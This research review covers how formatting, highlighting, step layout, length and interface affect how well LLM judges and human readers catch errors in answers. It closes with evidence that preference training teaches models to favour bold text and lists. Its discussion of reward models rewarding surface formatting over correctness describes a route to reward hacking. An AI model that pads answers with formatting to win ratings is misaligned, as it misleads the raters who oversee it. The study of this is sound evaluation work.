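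The flip rate also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across the twelve biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones. Its accuracy therefore fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%, although its overall flip rate was 10.2%. The published counts don't separate formatting from the other biases, so the net loss from formatting alone is unknown. To account for chance changes, Lukassen and colleagues send every original prompt twice and subtract the share of verdicts that change anyway. For the five 2026 LLM judges, that share ranged from about 2% to 9% on preference pairs.

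Zhou and colleagues count only verdicts that were initially correct, which excludes errors the judge would have made anyway. This follows their distinction between errors and biases. They treat every remaining flip as a bias, though some may have occurred because the formatting hid a mistake.

### Warning the judge or asking it to look again

The Capital One researchers tried two ways of making their judges more reliable without retraining them. First, they added a prompt warning that described formatting bias, stated that a beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong, and asked the judge not to penalize plain text. Second, they had the judge analyze, step by step, whether formatting had influenced its initial verdict, and then decide again using that analysis. For comparison, they also had a smaller model, trained to detect four other biases, write the analysis.

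| Judge | Errors with standard prompt | With warning | With second pass | With outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 27 | 14 | 30 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 44 | 46 | 22 | 57 |

All three judges made slightly more errors with the warning, though differences of two to four errors could be chance. The lack of any improvement is surprising, because a judge that took the warning as a hint and always chose the plain solution would have scored 100%.

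A similar warning worked well against invented citations, cutting Claude's errors from 106 to 47, gpt-oss's from 144 to 86 and Gemma's from 245 to 126. Perhaps the judges had been giving extra credit for citations, which they could stop doing when told to, but had given little for layout. If so, most errors on the layout pairs came from judges missing mistakes in the answers, whether or not the layout helped hide them. A bonus for layout that the judges can't suppress on request would also explain the result, so this is only weak evidence against a bonus.

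The second pass reduced errors for all three judges. Gemma's errors halved, too large a drop to attribute to chance, while Claude's fell by only four. The improvement may have little to do with bias. The first prompt didn't allow any explanation, but the second pass had the judge write out its reasoning, which gave it another chance to check the arithmetic. When the researchers asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, it made 13 errors, about as many as with no second pass. This suggests that mentioning formatting helps, but the difference is only five pairs. A second pass that asked the judge to recheck the calculation without mentioning bias would be a useful comparison.

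The second pass was less effective against citations than the warning was, correcting only 28 of Claude's 106 errors. In its analysis, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still found no bias in the verdict because the answer was relevant to the question. One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed. Claude identified the paper as fraudulent, then defended the answer that repeats its claim about vaccines on the grounds that this answer addresses the question more directly. The question is misleading, which partly excuses the verdict.

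Models may also be worse at recognizing that a judge has overlooked a flaw than that it was swayed by something superficial. In 2024, Ye and colleagues recommended protective phrases in judging prompts and had two models identify the bias in examples. GPT-4-Turbo recognized a preference for longer answers 90% of the time and Claude 3.5 did so every time, but they recognized fallacy oversight in only 52% and 46% of cases, respectively.

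Warnings can make judges doubt correct material as well as errors. When Shah and colleagues warned their judges that the record was incomplete, three of the four caught most of the errors they had been missing, but they also raised more false alarms about standards that were still valid. A forced choice between a right and a wrong answer doesn't detect this problem, because a judge that has become more suspicious of both can still pick the right one.

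Training can cause a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues trained a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B with extra wrong answers that had features such as attractive formatting, citations or an assertive tone. Across all the biases, the share of correct verdicts that flipped fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. But the trained judge did better on pairs altered to mislead it (77.4% correct) than on the original pairs (72.1%), probably because it had learned to count the misleading features against an answer. If so, it might also reject right answers for being well formatted. Testing that would require putting the formatting on the better answer.

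## Human readers judging true and false text as a chatbot reply, an article or an encyclopedia entry

LLM judges can often check an arithmetic answer themselves, so layout is less likely to mislead them, but people reading about an unfamiliar subject usually can't check what they read. Two research teams showed people true and false texts as a chatbot reply and in other formats, and compared how well readers told true from false in each. However, the teams changed the whole interface around the text, not the markdown in it.

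### The same answers from a chatbot, a voice assistant and an encyclopedia

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 1,222 people in total in the UK, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants received short answers to general questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. One group read the answers on a page that looked like Wikipedia, another watched a video of ChatGPT typing them, and a third watched a video of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking them.

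The researchers wrote an accurate answer to each question and a copy with two to four errors. Some errors were false facts, and others were contradictions that a careful reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer correctly advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises, but said the purpose was to avoid being noticed. Each participant saw accurate answers on half the topics and inaccurate ones on the rest, and the researchers swapped the halves for other participants. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

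People rated the accurate answers higher than the inaccurate ones, but the size of the gap depended on the format in both experiments (F = 9.36, p < 0.001 in the first; F = 5.89, p = 0.003 in the second). The effect was small, with format explaining about 3% of the variation in people's gaps in the first experiment and 2% in the second. The table gives the p-value for each pair of formats. The format with the smaller gap is listed first in each pair.

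| Comparison | Experiment 1 (556 people) | Experiment 2 (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant and encyclopedia page | < 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Voice assistant and chatbot | 0.02 | 0.665 |
| Chatbot and encyclopedia page | 0.212 | 0.029 |

Listeners can't go back over a sentence as readers can, so the poor result for the voice assistant is unsurprising. The last row is more relevant to this report because both formats are text. Anderl and colleagues conclude that people detected inaccuracies better in static text than in either conversational format. For the chatbot, only the second experiment supports this, because the difference in the first could easily be due to chance.

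The two experiments' results are consistent with each other. Their p-values correspond to z values of about 1.25 and 2.18, a difference that chance could easily explain, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.015. This combined value is slightly too low, because the first result suggested the hypothesis that the second experiment tested.

The second experiment also dropped two of the six topics, including the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people rated the inaccurate answer on bones slightly above the accurate one when it came from the chatbot or the voice assistant. Keeping that topic would probably have made the chatbot look worse, so dropping it is unlikely to have produced the difference.

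Brand names don't seem to explain the result either. Half the participants in the second experiment saw versions without branding, and the pattern was the same. When asked about sources in general, people said they trusted online encyclopedias most.

A simpler explanation is that people had to read the ChatGPT reply at the speed the video showed it being typed, but could read the encyclopedia page in any order and at their own speed. This could account for some missed errors and is unrelated to how a finished answer looks.

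### Whether ease of reading explains it

One theory is that good presentation might hide errors by increasing processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a message. People tend to find a message more credible when it is easier to process, as it is with large type, strong contrast and simple words. Markdown might have the same effect if a neat list is easier to read than a paragraph.

If fluency explained the results above, people should have found the chatbot's answers easier to understand than the encyclopedia's. Anderl and colleagues asked participants how easy the text was to understand, how much mental effort they had made, and how much social presence they felt, meaning the sense of interacting with an intelligent being.

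| | Voice assistant | Chatbot | Encyclopedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding (1–7), experiment 1 | 5.61 | 5.95 | 5.97 |
| Ease of understanding (1–7), experiment 2 | 5.45 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Mental effort (0–100), experiment 1 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Mental effort (0–100), experiment 2 | 77.5 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Social presence (1–7), experiment 1 | 3.41 | 3.72 | 2.49 |
| Social presence (1–7), experiment 2 | 3.26 | 3.53 | 2.56 |

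Fluency, or ease of understanding, is a poor explanation for these results. The two text formats did not differ significantly in fluency, and the small differences were in the opposite direction from what that explanation predicts. The voice assistant was the hardest to understand, yet its listeners were the worst at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

Fluency could still play a part in any effect of markdown. Participants rated ease of understanding only once, at the end, and most ratings were near the top of the scale, where differences are hard to detect. How easy information is to understand also differs from how easy a page is to scan. Anderl and colleagues did not vary fluency, and they suggest that future experiments do so with fonts that are harder to read.

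There is some evidence that readers don't necessarily find clearer text more credible. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people short texts on four topics, some from Wikipedia and some written by ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's texts clearer and spent about 5% less time per word on them, but rated them no more competent or trustworthy. However, the researchers had found no major errors in ChatGPT's texts, so the experiment can't show whether clearer writing makes false text more believable.

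The chatbot and the encyclopedia page differed much more in social presence, by about one point on the seven-point scale. This is a plausible explanation for the chatbot's higher credibility, and other work supports it. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) found that people rated a system's information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it and, in one context, when the system called itself "I".

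But these findings concern how credible people find information overall, so they are evidence of a credibility bonus for chatbots. Anderl and colleagues also used social presence to predict credibility, not the gap in credibility between accurate and inaccurate answers. Their analysis might explain why people believe chatbots more, but not why they are worse at spotting a chatbot's errors. The researchers warn that they did not vary social presence independently, so it may not cause the higher credibility either.

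### False health claims that gained credibility

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a larger effect in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Each person saw all four texts in one format and rated their credibility from 1 to 5.

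Two texts were true according to a fact-checking service. They said that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever, and that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections. The false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 (0.84 to 1.15) |
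| Chatbot reply | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 (0.38 to 0.69) |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 (0.20 to 0.54) |

Format did not significantly affect the ratings of true texts (p = 0.514), but readers rated false texts as more credible when they appeared as chatbot replies, and even more credible as forum posts. Format explained about 7% of the variation in the gap between ratings of true and false texts, compared with 2% or 3% in Anderl and colleagues' experiments.

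The true texts were rated about the same as a chatbot reply as they were as an article, but the gap between true and false texts nearly halved. If readers had simply given chatbots an extra 0.39 points, the true texts would have risen from 3.17 to 3.56 and the gap would have stayed at about one point. Dividing each gap by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of d′, which falls from about 1.2 for the article to 0.6 for the chatbot and 0.4 for the forum. These values are somewhat too high for a single text, because each person's score is an average of two, but the drop is large.

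Forum posts were rated higher than chatbot replies for both true texts (by 0.11) and false ones (by 0.27). The difference between these two gaps is small enough to be chance, so the forum format seems to have raised ratings in general. The username on the forum posts suggested that the author had health expertise, which could have made anything in the post more credible.

Huschens and colleagues showed their texts in three interfaces, resembling ChatGPT, Wikipedia and plain text, and found no differences in credibility. This may be because they didn't test any false texts, the only ones for which format mattered in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study. Anderl and colleagues suggest instead that the ChatGPT version was less conversational, but Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero also used still images of a chat and did find an effect.

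### Other ways to get the same pattern

The main weakness of the Polish study is that it had only two true claims and two false ones. Anderl and colleagues wrote an accurate and an inaccurate answer on every topic, so they could compare the two on the same subject. The Polish study compared claims about foot baths and vitamin C with claims about urine therapy and blood pressure, and the format may suit some of these subjects better than others.

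If people found home remedies more believable in a conversation than in an article, for example, the ratings for urine therapy and foot baths would both rise. If the text on vitamin C lost credibility at the same time, the average for the true texts could stay the same, even though the readers' ability to tell true from false had not changed. The statistical tests show that the result probably doesn't depend on which people took part, but not that it would hold for other claims. Separate results for the four texts, which the public data should provide, would show whether both false claims gained credibility.

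The rating scale could also disguise a bonus. The true texts scored close to 3, the neutral midpoint, and Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that people withheld judgement on claims they couldn't check. If readers were reluctant to go above 3 for such claims, a bonus would raise the ratings of false texts but not of true ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the spread of the ratings implies that many people rated true texts above 3. A better test would be to use the public data to calculate hit and false alarm rates at each cut-off on the five-point scale.

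The sample may have exaggerated the effect of format, because the researchers excluded 49 people who misidentified whether they had seen an article, a chat or a forum. People who don't notice the format may be less affected by it. The final sample was 80% women with an average age of 29, and about 69% of the original survey entries came from students who took part for course credit. How often people used language models made no difference to how credible they found the chatbot's texts.

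Both teams also measured credibility without asking people to identify the errors. Someone who noticed a mistake in a chatbot reply might still have given it a moderate rating, perhaps because they expect chatbots to make some mistakes. That would narrow the gap between ratings of true and false text even though the reader had noticed the error. This explanation seems less likely for the Polish texts, whose main claim was false, than for Anderl and colleagues' answers, which mixed errors with correct information.

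### Comparing the formats with markdown

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero matched the length and structure of the texts as closely as they could, so their chatbot replies shouldn't have had more headings or bullet points than the articles. The formats differed mainly in what surrounded the text. The article had a photograph and share buttons, the forum post had voting buttons and the expert-sounding username, and the chatbot reply had no pictures. The researchers say their results reflect each format as a whole, and they can't separate the effects of these details.

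Anderl and colleagues don't mention headings or lists in the answers. They made the encyclopedia version by inserting their text into the code of real Wikipedia pages. Bayer (2024), in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, says the result resembled the opening section or another part of a full article. The encyclopedia page was therefore probably the more structured of the two text formats, though the words were the same.

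People did better at judging true and false text presented as an encyclopedia page or an online article than as a chatbot reply, except in Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, where they did no worse. This is only weak evidence against the idea that structure hides errors, because people may read articles more critically than conversations for other reasons.

The effect of markdown on how well readers judge a chatbot reply is therefore hard to predict. Headings could make the reply look more like an article, the format in which readers were best at telling true from false. But readers may also see bullet points and bold type as typical of a chatbot, in which case markdown could make them even less critical than the chat format already did. The experiments do show that formatting could realistically hide errors from people, since the setting of a text appears to change how well they judge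 it even when the wording stays the same.

### How often readers miss errors anyway

Formatting can only hide errors that people would otherwise notice, and in some studies they notice very few. Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, had 96 crowd workers rate ten answers each. Half the answers contained errors that the researchers meant to be easy to detect. One question was how to combine hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer recommended Mendoza in Argentina, while the false one recommended Penedès in Spain and praised its Malbec, which the region doesn't produce.

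The researchers conclude that people couldn't recognize the factual errors. They report that errors had no significant effect on the ratings, although their table gives a p-value of 0.014 for the effect on perceived correctness. With 960 ratings, that p-value corresponds to a difference of only about 0.16 standard deviations between correct and false answers. If the correct answers scored higher, as one would expect, d′ was about 0.16, close to guessing.

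Some answers also linked to a source, which workers were free to open. The sources linked in false answers didn't support what the answers said. The links made no significant difference to workers' confidence in an answer. They also had no apparent effect on how well workers told correct answers from false ones, but workers were so poor at this that a link could hardly have made them worse.

Motivation and warnings don't always help people much in finding errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in a language model's analyses of sales data. Every task included explanations in ordinary language and a reminder that the model often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Only one person spotted many of the flaws, and nobody spotted some of the serious ones. For example, all ten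 missed that a plan to maximize sales had considered only past levels of advertising and other factors, so it could never recommend spending more than before. Many of the flaws were omissions like this, which are probably harder to notice than false statements. In a follow-up study, laying the analysis out in steps clearly helped people find one simple flaw.

People did better at judging medical advice in *But it sounded confident*. They generally recognized accurate advice and often identified inaccurate advice. Whether the chatbot used confident or tentative wording made little difference, whereas Park and colleagues found that confident wording led people to report fewer errors. One reason may be that participants generally rated the chatbot as confident whichever wording it used.

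## Highlighting, step layout and length when people check a model's reasoning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the markdown in an answer and counts the errors people catch. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, note that few studies have looked at how the structure of an answer, such as paragraphs or bullet points, affects how critically people read it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarizes controlled studies of how presentation changes people's responses to AI advice. It covers explanations, uncertain wording, sources and citations, but not layout. Researchers who notice formatting may remove it as a nuisance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT's answers varied in their use of paragraphs and lists, so they asked it for a single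 paragraph every time.

However, several closely related experiments vary the highlighting, step layout or length of an answer and have people judge whether it is right.

### Highlights on the same words

The closest study is *HoT*, short for "highlighted chain of thought" (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. In HoT, the model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then tags the same facts wherever they appear in its reasoning. The reader sees the tagged facts highlighted in color.

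The researchers took 60 correct and 60 wrong answers of this kind, half to arithmetic problems and half to questions about a short passage. They made plain copies by deleting the tags, so the wording stayed the same. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all highlighted or all plain, with at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper. This is nearly the ideal experiment for single answers, except that it tests highlights instead of markdown.

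The last two columns below, calculated from the published rates, give discrimination (d′) and reluctance to reject an answer (c).

| Format | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 seconds | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Highlighted | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 seconds | 1.14 | 0.45 |

With highlights, people let through 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. Most of the increase looks like leniency. If only c had changed, the share let through would have risen from 28% to about 40%, which accounts for 12 of the 17 points. The other five points come from the fall in d′.

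That fall of 0.25 would count as hiding errors, but it is uncertain. Even if all 630 or so judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.43 either way, so the true change could be anything from a large fall to a small rise. The change in c is clearer, at 0.34 with a margin of error of about 0.22.

The time limit also affects these results, because the researchers recorded an answer as rejected when someone ran out of time. That counts as a success if the answer was wrong and a false alarm if it was correct. The students with plain answers were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, which would make them look more suspicious, and worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones, than they were. Suppose that 10% of the plain judgements and 5% of the highlighted ones were time-outs, spread evenly over correct and wrong answers. Excluding the time-outs, d′ would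 be about 1.65 for plain answers and 1.28 for highlighted ones. The gap in d′ would widen to 0.37 and the gap in c would shrink to 0.25. The published rates may therefore understate how much the highlights hid errors.

The researchers print some of the wrong answers that people accepted, and one suggests how highlighting could hide an error. The question was how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The passage mentions kicks of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted the first two, missed the third and answered "two". A reader who follows the highlights from the question to the answer will find that everything matches. The missing highlight was a clue to the mistake, but only for someone who read the rest of the passage.

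Even without highlights, people in Park and colleagues' experiment missed the error and still reported high trust or agreement in 27.5% of trials with an omission, about twice the rate for contradictions and invented details.

Other accepted answers don't fit this explanation. One correctly highlighted the numbers in a problem about fog covering a city, then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights did not draw attention away from any missing fact. Readers who saw that the model had used the right numbers may have felt less need to check the multiplication, or they might have missed such a small error even without the highlights.

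Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right and highlights help whenever the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, people would judge 81.5% of highlighted answers correctly, compared with 78.2% of plain ones. But 5.6% of the highlighted answers they accepted would be wrong, compared with 3.8% of the plain ones. Someone who wants to save time might accept the extra errors, but they are a bigger problem in preference training, where the model learns to imitate the accepted answers.

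The researchers also gave 500 answers to LLM judges with and without the tags. With the tags, some judges rejected more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, and others rejected fewer. d′ calculated from these rates changed by 0.1 or less for four of the judges, including DeepSeek R1, but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models are old and most of the changes could be due to chance, so this is little evidence that the tags hid errors from them.

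### Color that marks likely errors

Highlighting can also help people catch errors, if it marks the right things. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 120 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length, and people looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3. A third of them saw plain text, a third saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and the rest saw those numbers in red and the others in green. The same search returned the same text in all three groups.

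The first two choices were easy because the tool gave accurate measurements, and people did well with or without color. For the third, the researchers made the first search return measurements that were often wrong and that the model was unsure about. On that choice, 26% of people chose the right car with plain text, 53% with red alone, and 58% with red and green.

People who saw colored numbers did better mainly because they searched again. Of those who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up search on the second choice, when the tool was right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, when it was wrong. With plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either choice. The color did more than make people suspicious in general, because they checked more when there was an error to find.

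Checking was unusually useful in this experiment because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every search except the first one in the third task. A second search would usually correct the error, whereas a real search tool might repeat it. The researchers also chose an error in which the model had low confidence. If a model had high confidence in a false number, the highlighting would show it in green. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code in which the model had low confidence.

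Red numbers helped because they appeared more often on wrong measurements than on right ones. The highlights in the student experiment marked the facts a model had used, correctly or not. Emphasis that is equally common on right and wrong answers can't directly help people tell them apart, though it can make people more lenient or change where they look. Ordinary markdown is probably closer to this kind of emphasis than to the red numbers. In the train example at the start, the wrong speed of 65 km/h is bold because it is the answer, and the right speed would have been bold too.

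People's opinions of the tool didn't reveal the problem. Those who saw plain text rated its reliability at 4.1 out of 5, although about three quarters of them had just chosen the wrong car. The two groups who saw color rated it 3.8 and 4.0, and neither rating differed significantly from 4.1.

### Breaking the reasoning into steps

The best evidence that layout can help comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). They asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems and name the faulty step in any they thought were wrong. One group read ordinary paragraphs that followed the solution's steps. The other groups used interactive versions of the same reasoning, presented as separate blocks of text, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram with arrows between the quantities.

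| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in blocks | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

All three interactive layouts beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, although the advantage of text in blocks on verdicts was only just significant (p = 0.047). The differences in time could be due to chance. The paper prints the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, so at least some of those figures are presumably copying mistakes. The comparisons between individual layouts have their own figures.

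The verdicts alone are poor evidence that students got better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of the ten solutions each student checked were wrong. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would score 90%, higher than any group did. The researchers chose this mix to cover nine types of error without tiring people out. But with only one correct solution per student, or about 30 for each layout, the study can't measure well how often students rejected correct solutions.

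The faulty step is much harder to guess, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a blind guess would be right about 14% to 25% of the time. With the diagram, students' success at naming the step rose by 19 points, more than the accuracy of their verdicts did. This suggests they could see more of the errors, because if the diagram had only made them more suspicious, they would have named the wrong step in most of their extra rejections.

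It is harder to say which part of the layout helped. All the interactive versions put the problem next to the solution, with a short summary of the problem's numbers, and gave each quantity the same color wherever it appeared. The blocks and the diagram also showed one step at a time. Students could check for miscopied numbers using the summary instead of searching the question. Markdown can separate steps and make words bold, but a chatbot's answer usually has no second panel. Of the three versions, the text in blocks is the most like a formatted answer, but it also had the summary, the colors and buttons for moving between steps.

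When facts were colored, people caught fewer errors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment but more in this one. Besides the extra features, the checking conditions also differed. These students had no time limit on each solution, and after seeing several wrong ones they had good reason to expect another. In the earlier experiment, half the answers were correct, and the students with highlights finished 24% sooner. Highlights may help people who are determined to find a mistake but reassure people who are in a hurry. People who are paid to compare chatbot answers are probably more often in a hurry.

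### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

A more elaborate structure doesn't necessarily help. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. One format gave a direct answer. The simplest reasoning format was a plain series of steps, and another showed the steps along with how often repeated attempts had agreed. Of the other three, one began with a plan, one divided the problem into subproblems and one filled in a general template. Fifty participants looked for errors and later chose the format they liked best.

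| Format | Favorite of | False alarms on correct reasoning | Faulty step named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then steps | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Steps with agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

People found nearly every planted error in the plain steps but only slightly more than half of those in the solutions with a plan. They also raised more false alarms about the planned solutions, which suggests they were worse at telling errors from correct reasoning rather than more lenient.

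These percentages come from small samples. They are consistent with people finding 21 of 22 errors in plain steps and 12 of 21 with a plan. That difference is unlikely to be chance, though these are two of the six formats and plain steps had the best result of all. The false alarm rates are consistent with 2 of 26 and 5 of 26, a difference that could easily be chance.

Each person also saw all six versions of the same problem in the error task, so someone who worked out the solution from one version could use it to check the next. The random order spreads this advantage across the formats, but the results still don't measure how well someone would check a single answer on first reading.

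Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats that are worse for checking, but their data support this only weakly. The 26% for plans and the 22% for plain steps differ by only two people (13 and 11). Many participants had also noticed what worked, since plain steps got the most votes (16) when the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to detect. People most often chose subproblems, the format with the second-best result, for showing where an error was.

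The formats also differ in content. A solution with a plan has an extra passage to read and compare with the steps, and GPT-5 wrote each version separately. The researchers acknowledge that length, wording and detail may explain part of the difference. Markdown answers often have this kind of structure too, since a model that adds headings may also add an overview or a summary. If the added text makes errors harder to find, removing the headings would not solve the problem.

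The plain steps in this experiment were already numbered separately, because participants had to pick the faulty one, so the result doesn't support using a solid block of prose. Together with the results for the interactive layouts, it suggests that separating the steps of a calculation helps people check it, but that extra layers of organization may not.

### Why length has to stay the same

Friedman and colleagues had 24 people judge 15 answers from GPT-5 to questions from a standard test of critical thinking. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers changed the final yes or no but left the reasoning intact, so the conclusion contradicted the argument. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table gives the estimates from their statistical model.

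| Length | Wrong answers rejected (95% interval) | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 24.5% (12.7% to 42.2%) | 28.5% |
| Medium | 54.2% (36.2% to 71.3%) | 18.9% |
| Long | 30.7% (16.9% to 49.1%) | 20.5% |

People rejected wrong short answers no more often than correct ones, giving a d′ of about −0.1. The d′ was about 1.0 for medium answers and 0.3 for long ones. If length caused these differences, its effect would be far larger than that of the highlights in the student experiment.

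Length may not have caused the peak in the middle. Each question had one answer of one length, and each length group had only two or three of the seven wrong answers, so one contradiction that was especially easy to spot could have produced the peak. The intervals also overlap, and longer answers took more time to read. The researchers recommend testing answers of about 50, 100 and 150 words that contain the same information, which would separate the effect of length from that of question difficulty.

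An experiment on markdown has the same problem if the formatted answers are longer, as they are in RM-Bench. If people caught fewer errors in the formatted answers, the extra length could be the reason. Length could also be the reason if they caught more, since the unformatted answers might have been too short and the formatted ones about right.

Some participants did notice the planted contradictions. One wrote that the breakdown seemed fine, "but then there is a switch at the end." The researchers suggest that separating the reasoning from the conclusion could make such mismatches easier to see. Headings would be a simple way to do that, so markdown might expose this type of error. But headings could also hide it if people read only the part under "Conclusion".

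### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

More supporting text can make people more likely to accept an answer without changing how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers had a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people ended up agreeing with Theta, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

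| Added to the answer | Agreed when correct | Agreed when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The first two values of d′ are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. This is a bonus in the sense used for formatting, and there is no sign that the explanation hid errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), however, found that when people checked AI answers against documents, an explanation from a language model led them to accept more answers than they did with the document alone. This went with poorer detection of errors.

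Sources had a different effect, raising agreement with correct answers and lowering it with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, so people could use them to check the answers, but 189 of the 308 never clicked any. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click. Some of that gap may be due to differences between the people who chose to click and those who didn't. Bullet points and bold type don't give people anything similar to check, so the benefit of sources is no reason to expect markdown to help.

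Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answer. For example, it answered yes to the question about Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half the continent's people in Brazil. Among people who saw a wrong answer with an explanation, 30.3% answered correctly if the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 16.7% if it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and these arose by chance, so those three questions may have been easier for other reasons.

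Even then, about 70% of people agreed with an answer that its own explanation disproved. Everything they needed to spot the error was in one paragraph of fewer than 180 words, so these answers would be useful for testing the effect of markdown. An experimenter could put the two populations on adjacent lines of a list, or put the "yes" in bold, while keeping the wording the same.

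## How preference training amplifies a taste for formatting

One reader's liking for bullet points affects one rating, but training on many thousands of ratings that share it can change how a model writes everything, because a model can add bullet points more easily than it can get more answers right. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced a preference for bold text and lists from preference data into reward models, and then into the answers of models they trained. Those models are now long out of date, but the study is unusually clear because the researchers controlled how much bias went into the training data.

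### What people, GPT-4 and reward models favored

The researchers first compared the preferred and rejected answers in public datasets. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers were longer (192 words on average, against 160) and more often had bold text, lists and exclamation marks. GPT-4 showed the same preferences, usually more strongly, and also favored emoji and links, which people did not. The answers in these datasets also differ in content, so part of the pattern may only mean that better models format more.

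They then took answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and removed only that pattern. The table shows how often each rater chose the version that kept it, across 200 pairs per pattern, counting a tie as half a choice.

| Rater | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 71% or 76% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 89% | 97% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B-v0.1 | 96% | 69% | 15% |
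| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 98% | 51% | 55% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 78% | 84% | 28% |

The paper gives two different figures for GPT-4 and lists. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. It favors bold text less than FsfairX does, but favors lists more.

In RM-Bench, the reward model FsfairX distinguished correct chat answers from incorrect ones about as well in markdown as in plain text, so a reward model can strongly favor bold text without any sign that formatting makes it worse at detecting errors.

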